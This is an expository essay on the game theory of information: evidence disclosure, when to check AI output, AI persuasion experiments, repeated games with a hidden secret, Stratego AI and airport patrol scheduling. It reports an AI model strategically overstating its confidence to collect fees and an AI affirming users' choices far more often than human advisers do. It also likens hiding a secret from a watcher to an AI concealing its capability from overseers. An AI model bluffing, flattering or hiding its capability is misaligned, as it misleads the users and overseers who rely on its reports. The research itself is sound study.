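The listener is better off if the adviser has evidence, which he can withhold but not forge. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, traces this kind of model to the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. Suppose every seller of a used car has an inspection report. The seller of the best car shows his. Buyers then assume that anyone who keeps quiet has a worse car, so the seller of the second-best car shows his too, and so on down to the seller of the worst car, who has nothing to gain by showing his. This works only if buyers know the reports exist.

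The listener also benefits from being able to check, even if she never does. Suppose the judge can find out the truth at a cost of one tenth of what a right verdict is worth to her. If an incriminating result were only 50% reliable, she would check. The prosecutor does better to make it 90% reliable, so that checking is no longer worthwhile. Of every 100 defendants, he can then incriminate the 30 guilty ones and only three or four innocent ones. He gets about 33 convictions, and the judge is right about 97% of the time without checking.

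Ignoring the advice is harder, because a listener who hears useful evidence will want to use it. It would help her to commit in advance to ignoring it. If the judge had committed to convict only on conclusive proof, the prosecutor's best option would be a perfect investigation.

A rival adviser can have the same effect. Half of the defendants whom the judge convicts are innocent, so a defence lawyer would want further tests on them. If both lawyers can order tests, at least one will want more until the judge knows the truth. Rivals can also help in cheap talk. Wolitzky shows that two advisers who both know the facts can keep each other honest if there is an action they both dislike. The listener acts on their reports if they agree and takes the disliked action if they disagree, so neither can gain by lying alone.

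Rivals are much less useful if they all rely on the same source. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models a scientific literature in which some papers repeat an AI's answer. If careful authors are right 80% of the time and more than 37.5% of papers copy the AI, the majority view is right only when the AI is.

### Trusting an AI or checking it

*AI-Augmented Research* also gives a rule for when to check. Let V be the value of using a correct result, D the damage from using a wrong one, and c the cost of checking. A reader should ignore the result if its probability of being correct is below c/V, trust it if the probability is above 1 − c/D, and check it in between. If V and D are both ten times c, the reader should check any result with a probability between 10% and 90%, as in the judge's case. If c is more than half of both V and D, checking is never worthwhile.

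*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice made participants much less likely to say they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong. Paying them for accuracy made them slightly more willing to say so, but the advice had about as large an effect as it did without payment.

However, a person can trust an AI too much without making any mistake in reasoning. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task herself, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. In an example based on the paper's illustrative numbers, succeeding instead of failing is worth 14 units of effort to the worker and 26 to her employer. Doing the task herself takes 1 unit of effort and succeeds 75% of the time, and she cannot spot the AI's mistakes. If the AI succeeds 65% of the time, handing over the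 task would lose her 1.4 units through extra failures and save her only 1, so she does it herself. If a better AI succeeds 70% of the time, she would lose only 0.7, so she hands over everything. The employer then loses 1.3 units through extra failures and, if it counts her effort at 30% of what it is worth to her, gains only 0.3 from the effort she saves, so the better AI leaves it worse off.

Huang and colleagues also applied the model to data from one clinician who diagnosed 38 patients with and without AI help. The clinician got every diagnosis right for 17 patients without the AI and 15 with it, and took about a third less time with the AI. The difference is only two patients, but it is in the direction the model predicts for someone who checks poorly.

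Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, argues that such choices can create a prisoner's dilemma. Each user saves effort by not checking, but all users would be better off if everyone checked, because shared standards of knowledge would not decline.

In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), users learn how good the AI really is only when they check, and otherwise get a noisy impression that is too favourable. A user who stops checking may therefore never find out that she should have continued.

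An AI's statements of confidence could help a user decide whether to give it a task, if she could believe them. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an AI agent that knows whether a task is easy or hard for it and reports high or low confidence. The user then does the task herself or pays the agent a fee, which it keeps even if it fails. Some agents always report honestly and others maximise their fees, and the user does not know which kind she has.

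The game lasts two rounds, so a fee-maximising agent has a reason to protect its reputation in the first. Honest reporting by such an agent is still not an equilibrium. If the user expected honesty, she would attribute any failure to bad luck, so the agent could bluff without harming its reputation. But if one failure would make the user stop trusting the agent, and the agent cares enough about the next fee, it bluffs on only some of the hard tasks.

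Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's place and told it its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 98% of easy tasks and 56% of hard ones. By their calculation, a user who took these reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. A user who knew exactly how often the model bluffed could recover only 29% of that loss, because the rest comes from information missing from the reports. Similarly, the client in the cheap talk example cannot work out the exact fraction even if she knows the adviser's bias. The users were simulated and the researchers gave the model its incentive, so the experiment shows how a model behaves when it has a stake in the user's decision, but not how often real models have one.

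An AI can also exaggerate without a stake in the outcome. When Arghal and colleagues gave the model real mathematics questions outside the game, its confidence averaged 82%, but it got only 73% right. Training probably caused this overconfidence. It does less harm than a strategic bias because a listener can correct for it. If the financial adviser added 1/20 to every figure out of habit, the client could subtract 1/20 to get the true figure. Outside the game, the model's confidence was still quite informative, averaging 28.5 percentage points higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Inside the game, this difference fell to 13.9 points.

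### How far AI advisers move people

Real listeners may not use Bayes' rule or know what the adviser wants. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment discussed here, in which 19 models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 British adults. The average conversation moved people's agreement by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. For GPT-4o, roughly 40% of the effect remained a month later. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 16 points, or 27 points if they disagreed at the start.

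This is difficult to explain with either model. A Bayesian listener cannot expect her belief to move in a particular direction, because she would have moved it already. The prosecutor changed the judge's verdicts, but the judge's average belief stayed at 30%. In the experiment, the set of positions was politically balanced, and people on average moved toward whichever one the AI defended. Agreement with a policy is not a probability, so this is not a strict test, but it suggests that listeners did not allow enough for the AI choosing its evidence.

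The models persuaded people mostly by giving evidence. Instructing them to use facts raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, while tailoring arguments to the listener added less than 1 point. But with this instruction, 62% of the claims made by the most persuasive version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of making so many claims. In the games Grossman and Milgrom modelled, the adviser also selects his facts, but he cannot make false claims, and the listener draws conclusions from what he leaves out.

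Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested what happens when listeners know more about the adviser. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. It shifted people's views by 12.6 points with no label and by 13.1 points with a label identifying it as AI. The label made no difference, probably because almost everyone could already tell it was AI. Views shifted by only 6.3 points in a third group, who saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would defend and an order to conceal its aim.

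In Bayesian persuasion, this disclosure would change nothing, because the listener already knows the adviser's rule. A real chatbot falls between the two models. Its instructions are fixed in advance, as the prosecutor's investigation is, but users usually cannot see them. Showing users the instructions helps only if the instructions shown are the real ones, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

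Conversations with AI can change what people do as well as what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 British adults, in which models encouraged people to sign real petitions. This raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic. The effects could be smaller elsewhere, because signing is a small commitment and the researchers paid participants.

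In both formal models, talk changes choices only by changing beliefs. In these experiments, the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were no better at getting signatures. Presenting facts about the issue was among the best approaches for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting people to sign. The effect on signing was largest among people who already supported the cause, which partly fits Bayesian persuasion, where a listener just below the threshold is the easiest to move. But helping people plan how they would sign was one of the best approaches for getting signatures, and it gives them no new information about whether they should sign.

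All these chatbots were instructed to persuade. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI instructed only to advise. The 572 participants included some who decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. This group planned to give an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to another person and £30.40 with no advice. These differences were not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out an effect of several pounds.

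The AI in this experiment did not have the fixed bias that cheap talk models assume. When the researchers asked it directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It also affirmed what the person wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. An adviser who agrees with whatever the listener says tells her nothing about the question, as in a babbling equilibrium. But a listener in that equilibrium knows the advice is uninformative, while these participants rated the AI as more trustworthy and more convincing than the human advisers.

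## The informed player who is watched: using a secret gives it away

An adviser can decide how much to say, but a player who acts on private information has less control over what she reveals, because anyone who watches her moves may work out what she knows. Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, mentions a conflict in which one side can understand the other's communications. If that side acts on every message it intercepts, the enemy will probably notice and change its code.

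In reports for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency from 1966 to 1968, which were published as a book in 1995, the mathematicians Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out when such a player should use her secret. In their model, one of several payoff tables is drawn at random, and the odds are common knowledge. Only the informed player learns which table was drawn. She and the watcher then play that table repeatedly. In each round they choose at the same time, then see each other's choice. The game is zero-sum, and both players care about the average payoff over a very long run of rounds.

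The watcher sees the moves but not the payoffs. Seeing the payoffs could give the secret away. *Efficient Strategy Computation in Zero-Sum Asymmetric Repeated Games* (Li and Shamma, 2017) gives the realistic example of an attacker jamming a wireless network, who can see which channel the network is using but cannot measure how much data gets through.

### A secret not worth using

Suppose the network has two channels and only one of them works. The operator knows which one, but the jammer knows only that channel 1 works with probability p. In each round, the operator uses one channel and the jammer jams one. The operator gets 1 if she uses the working channel and the jammer jams the other, and 0 otherwise.

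| | Channel 1 works: he jams 2 | Channel 1 works: he jams 1 | Channel 2 works: he jams 2 | Channel 2 works: he jams 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She uses 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| She uses 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let u(p) be the value of the game if the operator ignored which channel works. She would then earn p on average by using channel 1 while he jams channel 2, and 1 − p by using channel 2 while he jams channel 1. Her best strategy would be to use channel 1 with probability 1 − p, which earns p(1 − p) on average whichever channel he jams. So u(p) = p(1 − p), which is 1/4 when the two channels are equally likely to work.

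If she instead uses the working channel from the start, she gets 1/2 on average in the first round. But the jammer then knows which channel works and jams it from the second round on, so she gets nothing more. Over a long game, she does much better by ignoring what she knows.

Even slight use of the secret eventually gives it away. Suppose she uses the working channel 60% of the time. Against a jammer who tosses a coin, this earns her 0.30 per round instead of 0.25. But after 100 rounds, the jammer can identify the working channel with about 98% accuracy by guessing the one she has used more often. Once he jams the working channel in every round, she gets 0. A smaller bias would take him longer to detect, but it would earn her less in the meantime.

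So in the long run the operator can do no better than act as if she did not know which channel works. An AI that hides its capability from the people watching it faces a similar trade-off.

### A secret to use at once

The answer changes completely if the 1s in the table become −1s. Suppose both channels work but one has broken encryption, and again only the operator knows which. In each round, an eavesdropper listens to one channel, and the operator loses 1 if she uses the broken channel while he listens to it.

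If she ignored her secret, she would lose p(1 − p) per round on average, so u(p) = −p(1 − p). If she always uses the safe channel, she loses nothing in any round. The eavesdropper learns from her first move which channel is broken, but he cannot use this knowledge because she never uses that channel.

### The theorem

Aumann and Maschler proved that the long-run value of the game is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. A function is concave if a straight line between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph. A string pulled tight over the graph of u, from its end at p = 0 to its end at p = 1, traces this smallest function. The string's height at each belief p is the value of the game at that belief.

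In the jamming game, u is hump-shaped, so the string lies along the curve everywhere and the informed player gains nothing from the secret. In the eavesdropping game, u dips below 0 between its two ends, so the string runs straight across at 0.

Renault shows that the average shift in the watcher's belief in a round equals the average amount by which the informed player's behaviour depends on her secret. The proof depends on this equality, which means that she cannot use the secret without shifting his belief.

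The uninformed player's belief can move only so much in total. It always stays between 0 and 1, and like the judge in Bayesian persuasion, he cannot expect it to rise or fall. If it starts at 1/2, the squares of all its changes add up to at most 1/4 on average. An informed player who shifted it by 0.1 every round could do so for at most 25 rounds on average.

After that, the watcher's belief settles near some final value q, and she plays almost as if she had no secret. A watcher who responds well will then hold her to about u(q). Her final result is an average of u over the beliefs at which he might settle, and those beliefs must average to p. The best average she can reach is the height of the string.

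### Half a secret

In Renault's third example, the informed player should reveal only part of her secret. There are two states, a and b. The informed player chooses Top or Bottom, and the watcher chooses Left, Middle or Right. The table gives her payoffs.

| | a: Left | a: Middle | a: Right | b: Left | b: Middle | b: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

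Suppose the two states are equally likely. If she ignores her secret, the watcher can play Right every time, and her gains and losses average out to 0. If she reveals it, he plays Middle in state a and Left in state b, and she gets 0 again.

The informed player can get 1 by revealing part of her secret. Before the first round, she picks a row at random, then plays it in every round. She picks Top with probability 3/4 in state a and 1/4 in state b. *Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information* (Gilpin and Sandholm, 2008) shows what the watcher learns from this if he knows her strategy. When he sees Top, he uses Bayes' rule to calculate that the probability of state a is (0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 3/4. When he sees Bottom, the probability of state a is 1/4.

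After Top, he believes the state is a with probability 3/4, so he would lose 3 per round on average by playing Left and 1 by playing either Middle or Right. With Middle he loses nothing in state a but 4 in state b, so he needs to be nearly certain of state a to keep his average loss small. Right keeps it small only while he has little idea of the state, because otherwise the row she has chosen probably suits the state. A belief of 3/4 falls between these two cases, so neither column keeps his loss small. The same holds after Bottom, with Left in place of Middle. He learns nothing more from later rounds, because she never changes her row.

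The graph of u is shaped like an M, with height 0 at p = 0, 1/2 and 1, and peaks of height 1 at p = 1/4 and 3/4. The string is flat between the peaks, so the value at p = 1/2 is 1. The lottery moves the watcher's belief from the dip at p = 1/2 to one of the peaks.

The same method works for other starting probabilities p of state a. To bring the watcher to belief q with overall probability w, the informed player gives the signal for q with probability wq/p in state a and w(1 − q)/(1 − p) in state b. If p were 0.4, she would need to bring him to 3/4 in 30% of cases and to 1/4 in the other 70%, since these average to 0.4. She would therefore pick Top with probability 0.3 × 0.75 / 0.4 = 0.5625 in state a and 0.3 × 0.25 / 0.6 = 0.125 in state b.

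### What the watcher can guarantee

So far the watcher has known the informed player's strategy. In practice he usually does not know it, so he cannot calculate what her moves reveal. But he can still keep her from getting more than the value of the game.

In the M-shaped game with equally likely states, he can play Right half the time. The rest of the time, he plays Middle if she played Top in the previous round and Left if she played Bottom. Suppose the state is a. If she keeps playing Top, she gets 2 half the time and 0 half the time. If she keeps playing Bottom, she gets −2 half the time and 4 half the time. Both average 1. She gets −1 on average in a round where she switches from Top to Bottom and 3 when she switches back, so alternating also averages 1. In state b, the averages are the same except that the −1 and the 3 are swapped.

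She therefore gets 1 in the long run whatever she does, so she has no reason to depart from the lottery. The prosecutor in Bayesian persuasion had to commit to his investigation in advance, but here the lottery is part of an equilibrium without any commitment.

The jammer needs a more elaborate method, because if he simply tosses a coin in every round, the operator can use the working channel every time and get 1/2. To hold her to 1/4, he can keep two running averages of her earnings, one assuming that channel 1 works and the other assuming that channel 2 works. He can calculate both from the moves alone. If only the average for channel 1 is above 1/4, he jams channel 1, and likewise for channel 2. If both are above 1/4, he jams one at random, with probabilities proportional to how far each average exceeds 1/4. If neither is, he can do as he likes.

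This applies the mathematician David Blackwell's 1956 theorem on games with several payoffs at once. The theorem guarantees that in the long run neither average stays above 1/4, whatever the operator does, so the jammer never needs to find out which channel works.

### When the theorem does not apply

The theorem assumes that the players have opposed interests. If the jammer were a colleague who also wanted the data to get through, both would get the payoffs in the table. The operator should then use the working channel at once, and her colleague would leave it clear from the second round on. Each would get 1 per round from that point, up from the 1/4 that the operator gets against a jammer. When interests only partly conflict, there is usually no single value. *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side* describes the set of payoffs that patient players can reach in equilibrium.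 One condition for equilibrium is that an informed player cannot gain by behaving as if she had a different secret.

A secret is also worth more per round in a short game. In a single round of the jamming game with equally likely channels, it raises the operator's payoff from 1/4 to 1/2. In a game of T rounds, she can save the secret for the last round, when the jammer has no time left to respond. This earns her an average of 1/4 + 1/(4T) per round. Using it more gradually might earn more, but Renault's general bound for such games limits her average to 1/4 + 1/√T, which is 0.35 for 100 rounds and 0.26 for 10,000.

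Impatience has a similar effect. If the first round matters more to her than all later rounds together, using the secret at once is better than never using it.

Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025), in *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, study players who care about something other than their average payoff, such as an investor who also dislikes fluctuations. If only long-run behaviour matters, the most an informed player can guarantee is still the height of the string, and she needs to reveal information only once, at the start. However, the watcher may no longer have one strategy that holds her to this amount whatever she does, and he might need to know her strategy before choosing his own.

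Even in the ordinary game, the watcher has to know the initial odds to do as well as the theorem guarantees. If channel 1 works with probability 0.9, the jammer should aim to hold the operator to 0.01 per round if channel 1 works and 0.81 if channel 2 works, which averages 0.09. If he aims for these figures when the channels are equally likely to work, he could lose up to 0.41 per round instead of 0.25. A jammer who doesn't know the odds can still aim for 0.25 in both cases, and he will lose at most 0.25 per round in the long run.

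*A 2-Person Game with Lack of Information on 1½ Sides* (Sorin and Zamir, 1985) shows that even when the informed player knows the true table, the game may have no value if she is unsure what the watcher believes about it. The most she can guarantee herself may then be less than the lowest payoff he can hold her to.

*Information Spillover in Multiple Zero-sum Games* (2021) shows that an informed player who uses the same secret against two opponents at once cannot always earn the sum of what the two games are worth separately. Suppose her secret determines which channel works in a jamming game and which channel has broken encryption in an eavesdropping game, and both opponents see her moves in both games. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the jamming game alone is worth 1/4 to her and the eavesdropping game alone is worth 0, but together they are worth 0. If she avoids the channel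 with broken encryption, the jammer learns which channel to jam, and if she hides the secret, she loses to the eavesdropper as much as she gains from the jammer.

The secret may also change during the game. *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan, 2019) studies games in which the table switches at random and only the informed player sees the switches. The watcher's old information becomes outdated, so his belief drifts even when she reveals nothing. Her best strategy generally alternates between periods of revealing nothing and periods of revealing a little, to keep his belief away from values at which she earns less.

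In the M-shaped game, she can do this simply. Suppose each state turns into the other with the same small probability in every round. After the opening lottery, she changes rows whenever the state changes. The watcher learns about every change as it happens, but he never becomes more than 75% sure which state he is in, and she still gets at least 1 per round on average.

### Calling plays in football

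In American football, the attacking team knows which play it has called, and the defence has to work it out from how the players move. *Solving Football by Exploiting Equilibrium Structure of 2p0s Differential Games* (Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a zero-sum game with one-sided information. Each side has eleven players, and there are two possible plays. In one, a running back tries to push straight through the defence. In the other, the quarterback throws to a receiver further upfield. The defence knows only the odds of each play.

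Unlike in a repeated game, each movement changes the positions from which the players continue, so the informed player may do best to hide its information at first and use it later. In a simpler game in the same paper, an attacker knows which of two targets it must reach, and a defender tries to get closer to that target. The attacker's best strategy is often to head for a point between the targets, as if it did not know which was the real one, and then turn towards the real one at a moment that depends on how fast each side can move and how heavily effort counts against it.

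The football game is far too large to search directly. Each of the 22 players chooses an acceleration in two directions at each of 10 time steps. Even if each direction allowed only 10 values, there would be 10^440 possible sequences of moves.

When there are only two possible plays, a tight string that does not lie on the curve at some belief touches the curve at one point on either side of that belief. The attackers therefore need at most two combinations of movements at any moment, one to bring the defence to each of those two beliefs. Ghimire and colleagues prove that this holds in their game as well as in repeated games, and that the defence needs at most three combinations. This keeps the problem manageable, because over 10 steps there are 2^10 = 1,024 paths to consider for the attack and 3^10 = 59,049 for the defence. The program still has to work out the movements themselves, but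 it took only about 30 minutes on a laptop.

In the solution, the attackers hide their play for half a second. Coaches estimate that real teams have about one second before the play becomes clear. The two figures agree only roughly, and the model simplifies football, with players moving on a flat plane and tackles gradually slowing them down. But the calculation produced the disguise without anyone programming it, and it also produced manoeuvres that resemble real ones, such as faking a move and then going out wide.

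### Hidden information on a larger scale

Methods that calculate with beliefs need much more computation as the number of possible secrets grows. Gilpin and Sandholm's algorithm for the repeated game computes u at evenly spaced beliefs and then finds the string. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and an accuracy of 0.01, it has to evaluate u at 101 beliefs when there are two possible tables, and at over four trillion when there are ten.

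In most games, both players have secrets, and Aumann and Maschler's theorem does not fully extend to these games. Renault describes a repeated game of this kind in which one player can guarantee a payoff of at most −1/4, but the other cannot hold that payoff below 0, so the game has no long-run value. Games that must end after a limited number of moves always have a value, but finding good strategies for them can be extremely hard.

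The board game Stratego was long a prominent example. Each player arranges 40 pieces in secret, in one of more than 10^33 possible ways, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em poker. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players see what the two pieces are, and at least one of the pieces leaves the board. A player who attacks with a strong piece therefore reveals where it is. This is the informed player's problem, but with many secrets on each side. Industrial laboratories had spent years and millions of dollars on Stratego, but the best human players still played better than the programs.

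*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that by August 2025 an AI called Ataraxos had beaten Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. It also won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees at the 2025 world championship. Training it cost a few thousand dollars.

Ataraxos learned by playing against itself. In games with hidden information, this can lead to a cycle in which each new strategy beats the last one but loses to an older one. Sokota and colleagues prevented this by limiting how far the strategy could change at each step. They allowed larger changes early in training than later, and matched the size of the changes to a stabilising term.

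Ataraxos uses a separate neural network trained to predict the opponent's hidden pieces from the course of the game. Before each move, it samples likely arrangements from this network, tries out possible moves against them, and adjusts its strategy based on the results. It therefore never has to list all the arrangements or calculate with every possible belief about them.

The match against Niemeijer also tested whether a person could exploit the program. It lasted three weeks, so he had time to prepare between games, and he knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him. He earned an extra $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Twenty games cannot show that Ataraxos has no weakness, but Niemeijer was one of the best people to look for one, and he won only once.

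The same techniques worked in Barrage Stratego, a faster version with eight pieces per side. The AI won all four of its 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players, each a two-time world champion. It also beat the previous best programs at dou dizhu, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. It set new records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. All these games have fixed rules that a computer can simulate quickly and exactly, which the method requires. A conflict or a negotiation is much harder to simulate, because people may do things that the simulation's designers didn't think to include.

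## The patrol: the defender commits and the attacker watches

The jammer watched the network operator to learn something she wanted to keep secret. A burglar watches a warehouse to learn how often a guard comes by, but the owner may be glad to let him find out.

Game theorists model this as a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. The leader fixes a strategy, and the follower sees it before choosing a best response. In a security game, the leader is the defender and the follower is an attacker who studies the defences before striking.

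### Committing to a patrol

Suppose a guard costs the owner 1 per night, and a night without a break-in is worth 2 more to her than a night with one. The guard can get the burglar arrested but always arrives too late to save the goods. The burglar gets 1 if he breaks in on an unguarded night or stays away on a guarded one, and 0 otherwise. The table gives the owner's payoff first.

| | He breaks in | He stays away |
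|---|---|---|
| Top: no guard | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom: guard | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both choose at the same time, the owner never hires a guard, because she is better off by 1 without one whatever the burglar does. The burglar can work this out, so he breaks in and she gets 2.

If she commits to a guard every night and the burglar sees this, he stays away and she gets 3. She can do better by hiring a guard on half the nights, chosen at random. He then does equally well by breaking in or staying away. If he stays away, she gets the average of 4 and 3, which is 3.5. If she hired a guard on fewer nights, he would break in and she would get at most 2. So 3.5 is her Stackelberg value, the most a leader can get by committing to a strategy that the follower sees.

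Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, uses the same game with the leader's payoffs lowered by 1. He stresses that committing to a mixture is different from randomly picking a commitment that the other player can see. The burglar knows that a guard comes half the time, but not whether one is coming tonight. If he could check before deciding, he would break in on every unguarded night, and the owner would average only 2.5, so she would do better to hire a guard every night. As with the spy in matching pennies, randomising only helps if the watcher can't see the draw.

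In a zero-sum game such as the penalty kick, this kind of commitment gains the leader nothing. The owner gains because her interests partly agree with the burglar's, since both prefer that the burglar stay away if there is a guard. Committing to a single action can leave the leader worse off. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, a player who announces "rock" and must play it will lose to paper. But *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) cites a proof by Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir that being able to commit to a mixture never lowers the leader's equilibrium payoff.

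It is less clear why the burglar should believe the owner, since she could save 1 every evening by cancelling the guard. The usual answer, which Conitzer gives in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016), is reputation. If she cancels too often, the burglar will notice and start breaking in. He might also learn the odds from his own attempts, and someone who could run a copy of her scheduling program would not need to watch at all. Reputation works only for what he can observe. If he can see the guard's car but not whether the guard is awake, the owner can commit to how often the car is there, but not to the guard being awake.

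### Leaving a margin

With a guard on exactly 50% of nights, the burglar is indifferent between breaking in and staying away. The owner gets 3.5 if he stays away but only 1.5 if he breaks in. Most models have the follower break ties in the leader's favour, and the resulting solution is called a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The usual justification is that the leader can break the tie herself with almost no loss of payoff. With a guard on 51% of nights, the burglar strictly prefers to stay away and the owner gets 3.49.

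This is true, but it relies on a very careful burglar. At 51%, breaking in lowers his payoff by only 0.02 on average, while it lowers the owner's by 2. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) proves that this weakness is typical. If the leader's payoffs are random draws from any continuous distribution, with probability 1 her best commitment is either a single action or a mixture at which the follower has another best response that is worse for her.

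As long as the burglar's choice stays the same, each extra guarded night changes the owner's payoff by the same amount. She therefore keeps adding or removing guarded nights, whichever raises her payoff, until she reaches either a single action or the point where he is about to switch. Zero-sum games are an exception because all the follower's best responses give the leader the same payoff.

Bulinski and colleagues recommend strategies that allow for a follower whose response is slightly worse than his best one. With a guard on 60% of nights, the owner gets 3.4, and a burglar who breaks in by mistake gives up 0.2, ten times as much as before.

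### Checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

In August 2007, the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to decide where to put vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport. From November, it also scheduled dog patrols in the terminals. The airport had 60 to 70 million passengers a year and too few officers to watch every road.

Pita, Jain and colleagues describe the model in *Deployed ARMOR Protection*. The police move first, choosing how often to place checkpoints on each combination of roads. An attacker sees these odds and then picks a road or decides not to attack. The police do not know what type of attacker they face, so the model includes several, from amateurs to well-funded terrorists, each with a probability. The payoffs depend on how much damage an attack by the chosen road would do and on the chance that a checkpoint catches the attacker,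 which falls as traffic gets heavier. The game is not zero-sum, because even an attacker who gets caught may value the publicity.

*Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning* (Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues, 2012) reports that security experts supplied formulas for the payoffs, based on things like passenger numbers and the cost of the buildings. ARMOR uses these formulas to build a new game for each time slot on each day.

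A small example shows why the police should not give every road equal attention. Suppose they have one checkpoint for two roads. If the attacker takes the first road, the payoffs are Jain and colleagues' illustrative ones: the police get 5 and the attacker −10 if the checkpoint is there, and the police get −20 and the attacker 30 if it is not. The second road leads to a less valuable target. Its payoffs are the same with a checkpoint, but without one the police get −10 and the attacker 10.

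If the police toss a coin to choose which road to guard, the attacker expects 10 from the first road and 0 from the second. He takes the first, and the police average −7.5. If they guard the first road two thirds of the time, he expects 3.3 from either road, and the police average −3.3 if he still takes the first. Guarding it any more often would send him to the second road, where they would lose at least 5 on average.

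In general, a program can find the defender's best mixture by going through the attacker's possible responses one at a time. For each response, it finds the best mixture for the defender among those that make that response optimal for the attacker, and then it keeps the best of these mixtures. In the warehouse game, the best mixture that leads to a break-in is no guard, worth 2 to the defender, and the best that keeps the burglar away is a guard half the time, worth 3.5.

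With several types of attacker, this method has to check every combination of responses. Four types with eight options each give 8^4 = 4,096 combinations. ARMOR's solver, DOBSS, avoids listing them by handling each type separately within a single optimisation problem. In the game for the dog patrols, where the police had 784 options, DOBSS found a solution for four types of attacker in under 80 seconds. The older method could not solve the game for more than two types in 20 minutes.

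ARMOR then draws the actual schedule at random. If two checkpoints are available for roads A, B and C, and C matters least, the solution might be to cover A and B 70% of the time, A and C 15%, and B and C 15%. Officers can require or forbid a checkpoint, for example after a tip-off. If they forbid checkpoints on C, the police will always be on A and B, and an attacker who noticed could use C safely. ARMOR therefore warns officers when such changes distort the odds too much.

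### Did the checkpoints work?

Police had inspected 285,589 vehicles at ARMOR's checkpoints by January 2009. Jain and colleagues report that in 2008 the police found 30 drug offences at checkpoints, compared with 4 in the 15 months before ARMOR. In January 2009 alone, they found loaded guns several times, including 16 handguns and several other firearms on one occasion.

These figures are weak evidence. Jain and colleagues point out that the number of checkpoints varied over the period. People who drive drugs through a checkpoint have also probably not studied the schedule. And a schedule that deterred attackers would leave less for the police to find, so it is unclear whether the figures should rise or fall.

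The researchers did not attempt a controlled trial. It would have required alternating between the old and new methods for many months while threats and passenger numbers stayed the same. Attackers also respond to what they have seen over time, so one who had watched both methods would behave differently from one who had watched only ARMOR.

They relied partly on simulations instead. ARMOR's schedules gave the police an average payoff of 1.11 with three dog teams, while six teams assigned with equal odds averaged −1.47. With equal numbers of teams, ARMOR was bound to win, because the simulations used the same payoffs and the same well-informed attacker that it is designed for. Beating twice as many teams is more impressive, but the result still depends on those payoffs being right. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) acknowledges that ARMOR's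 schedules are optimal only if the payoffs are correct.

A better argument for ARMOR is that the old schedules were predictable. The police had rotated their checkpoints with some random changes, but never used the same road two days in a row. An attacker who saw a checkpoint on a road therefore knew that it wouldn't be there the next day. In simulations with an attacker who looked for such patterns, schedules of the old kind did worse than ARMOR's. The police kept using ARMOR after a six-month trial, and senior officers said it had made the airport safer, although they had no way of measuring this either.

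### How well can an attacker see?

The attacker in ARMOR's model knows the exact odds, but a real attacker has to estimate them. During one shift at the airport, the police used checkpoint 2 about 5% of the time in one week and 24% in the next, so an attacker who watched only the first week would have had a poor idea of the second.

Suppose the burglar watches the warehouse for 25 nights and breaks in if he has seen a guard on fewer than half of them. If the owner hires a guard on 51% of nights, there is a 0.46 probability that he will underestimate how often she does and break in. She will then get about 2.57 on average, less than the 3 she would get by hiring a guard every night. If she hires a guard on 70% of nights, the probability of a break-in falls to about 0.02, and she will get about 3.27. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) also warns against using the ideal commitment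 when the follower has few observations. In one of its examples, the advantage of commitment disappears completely.

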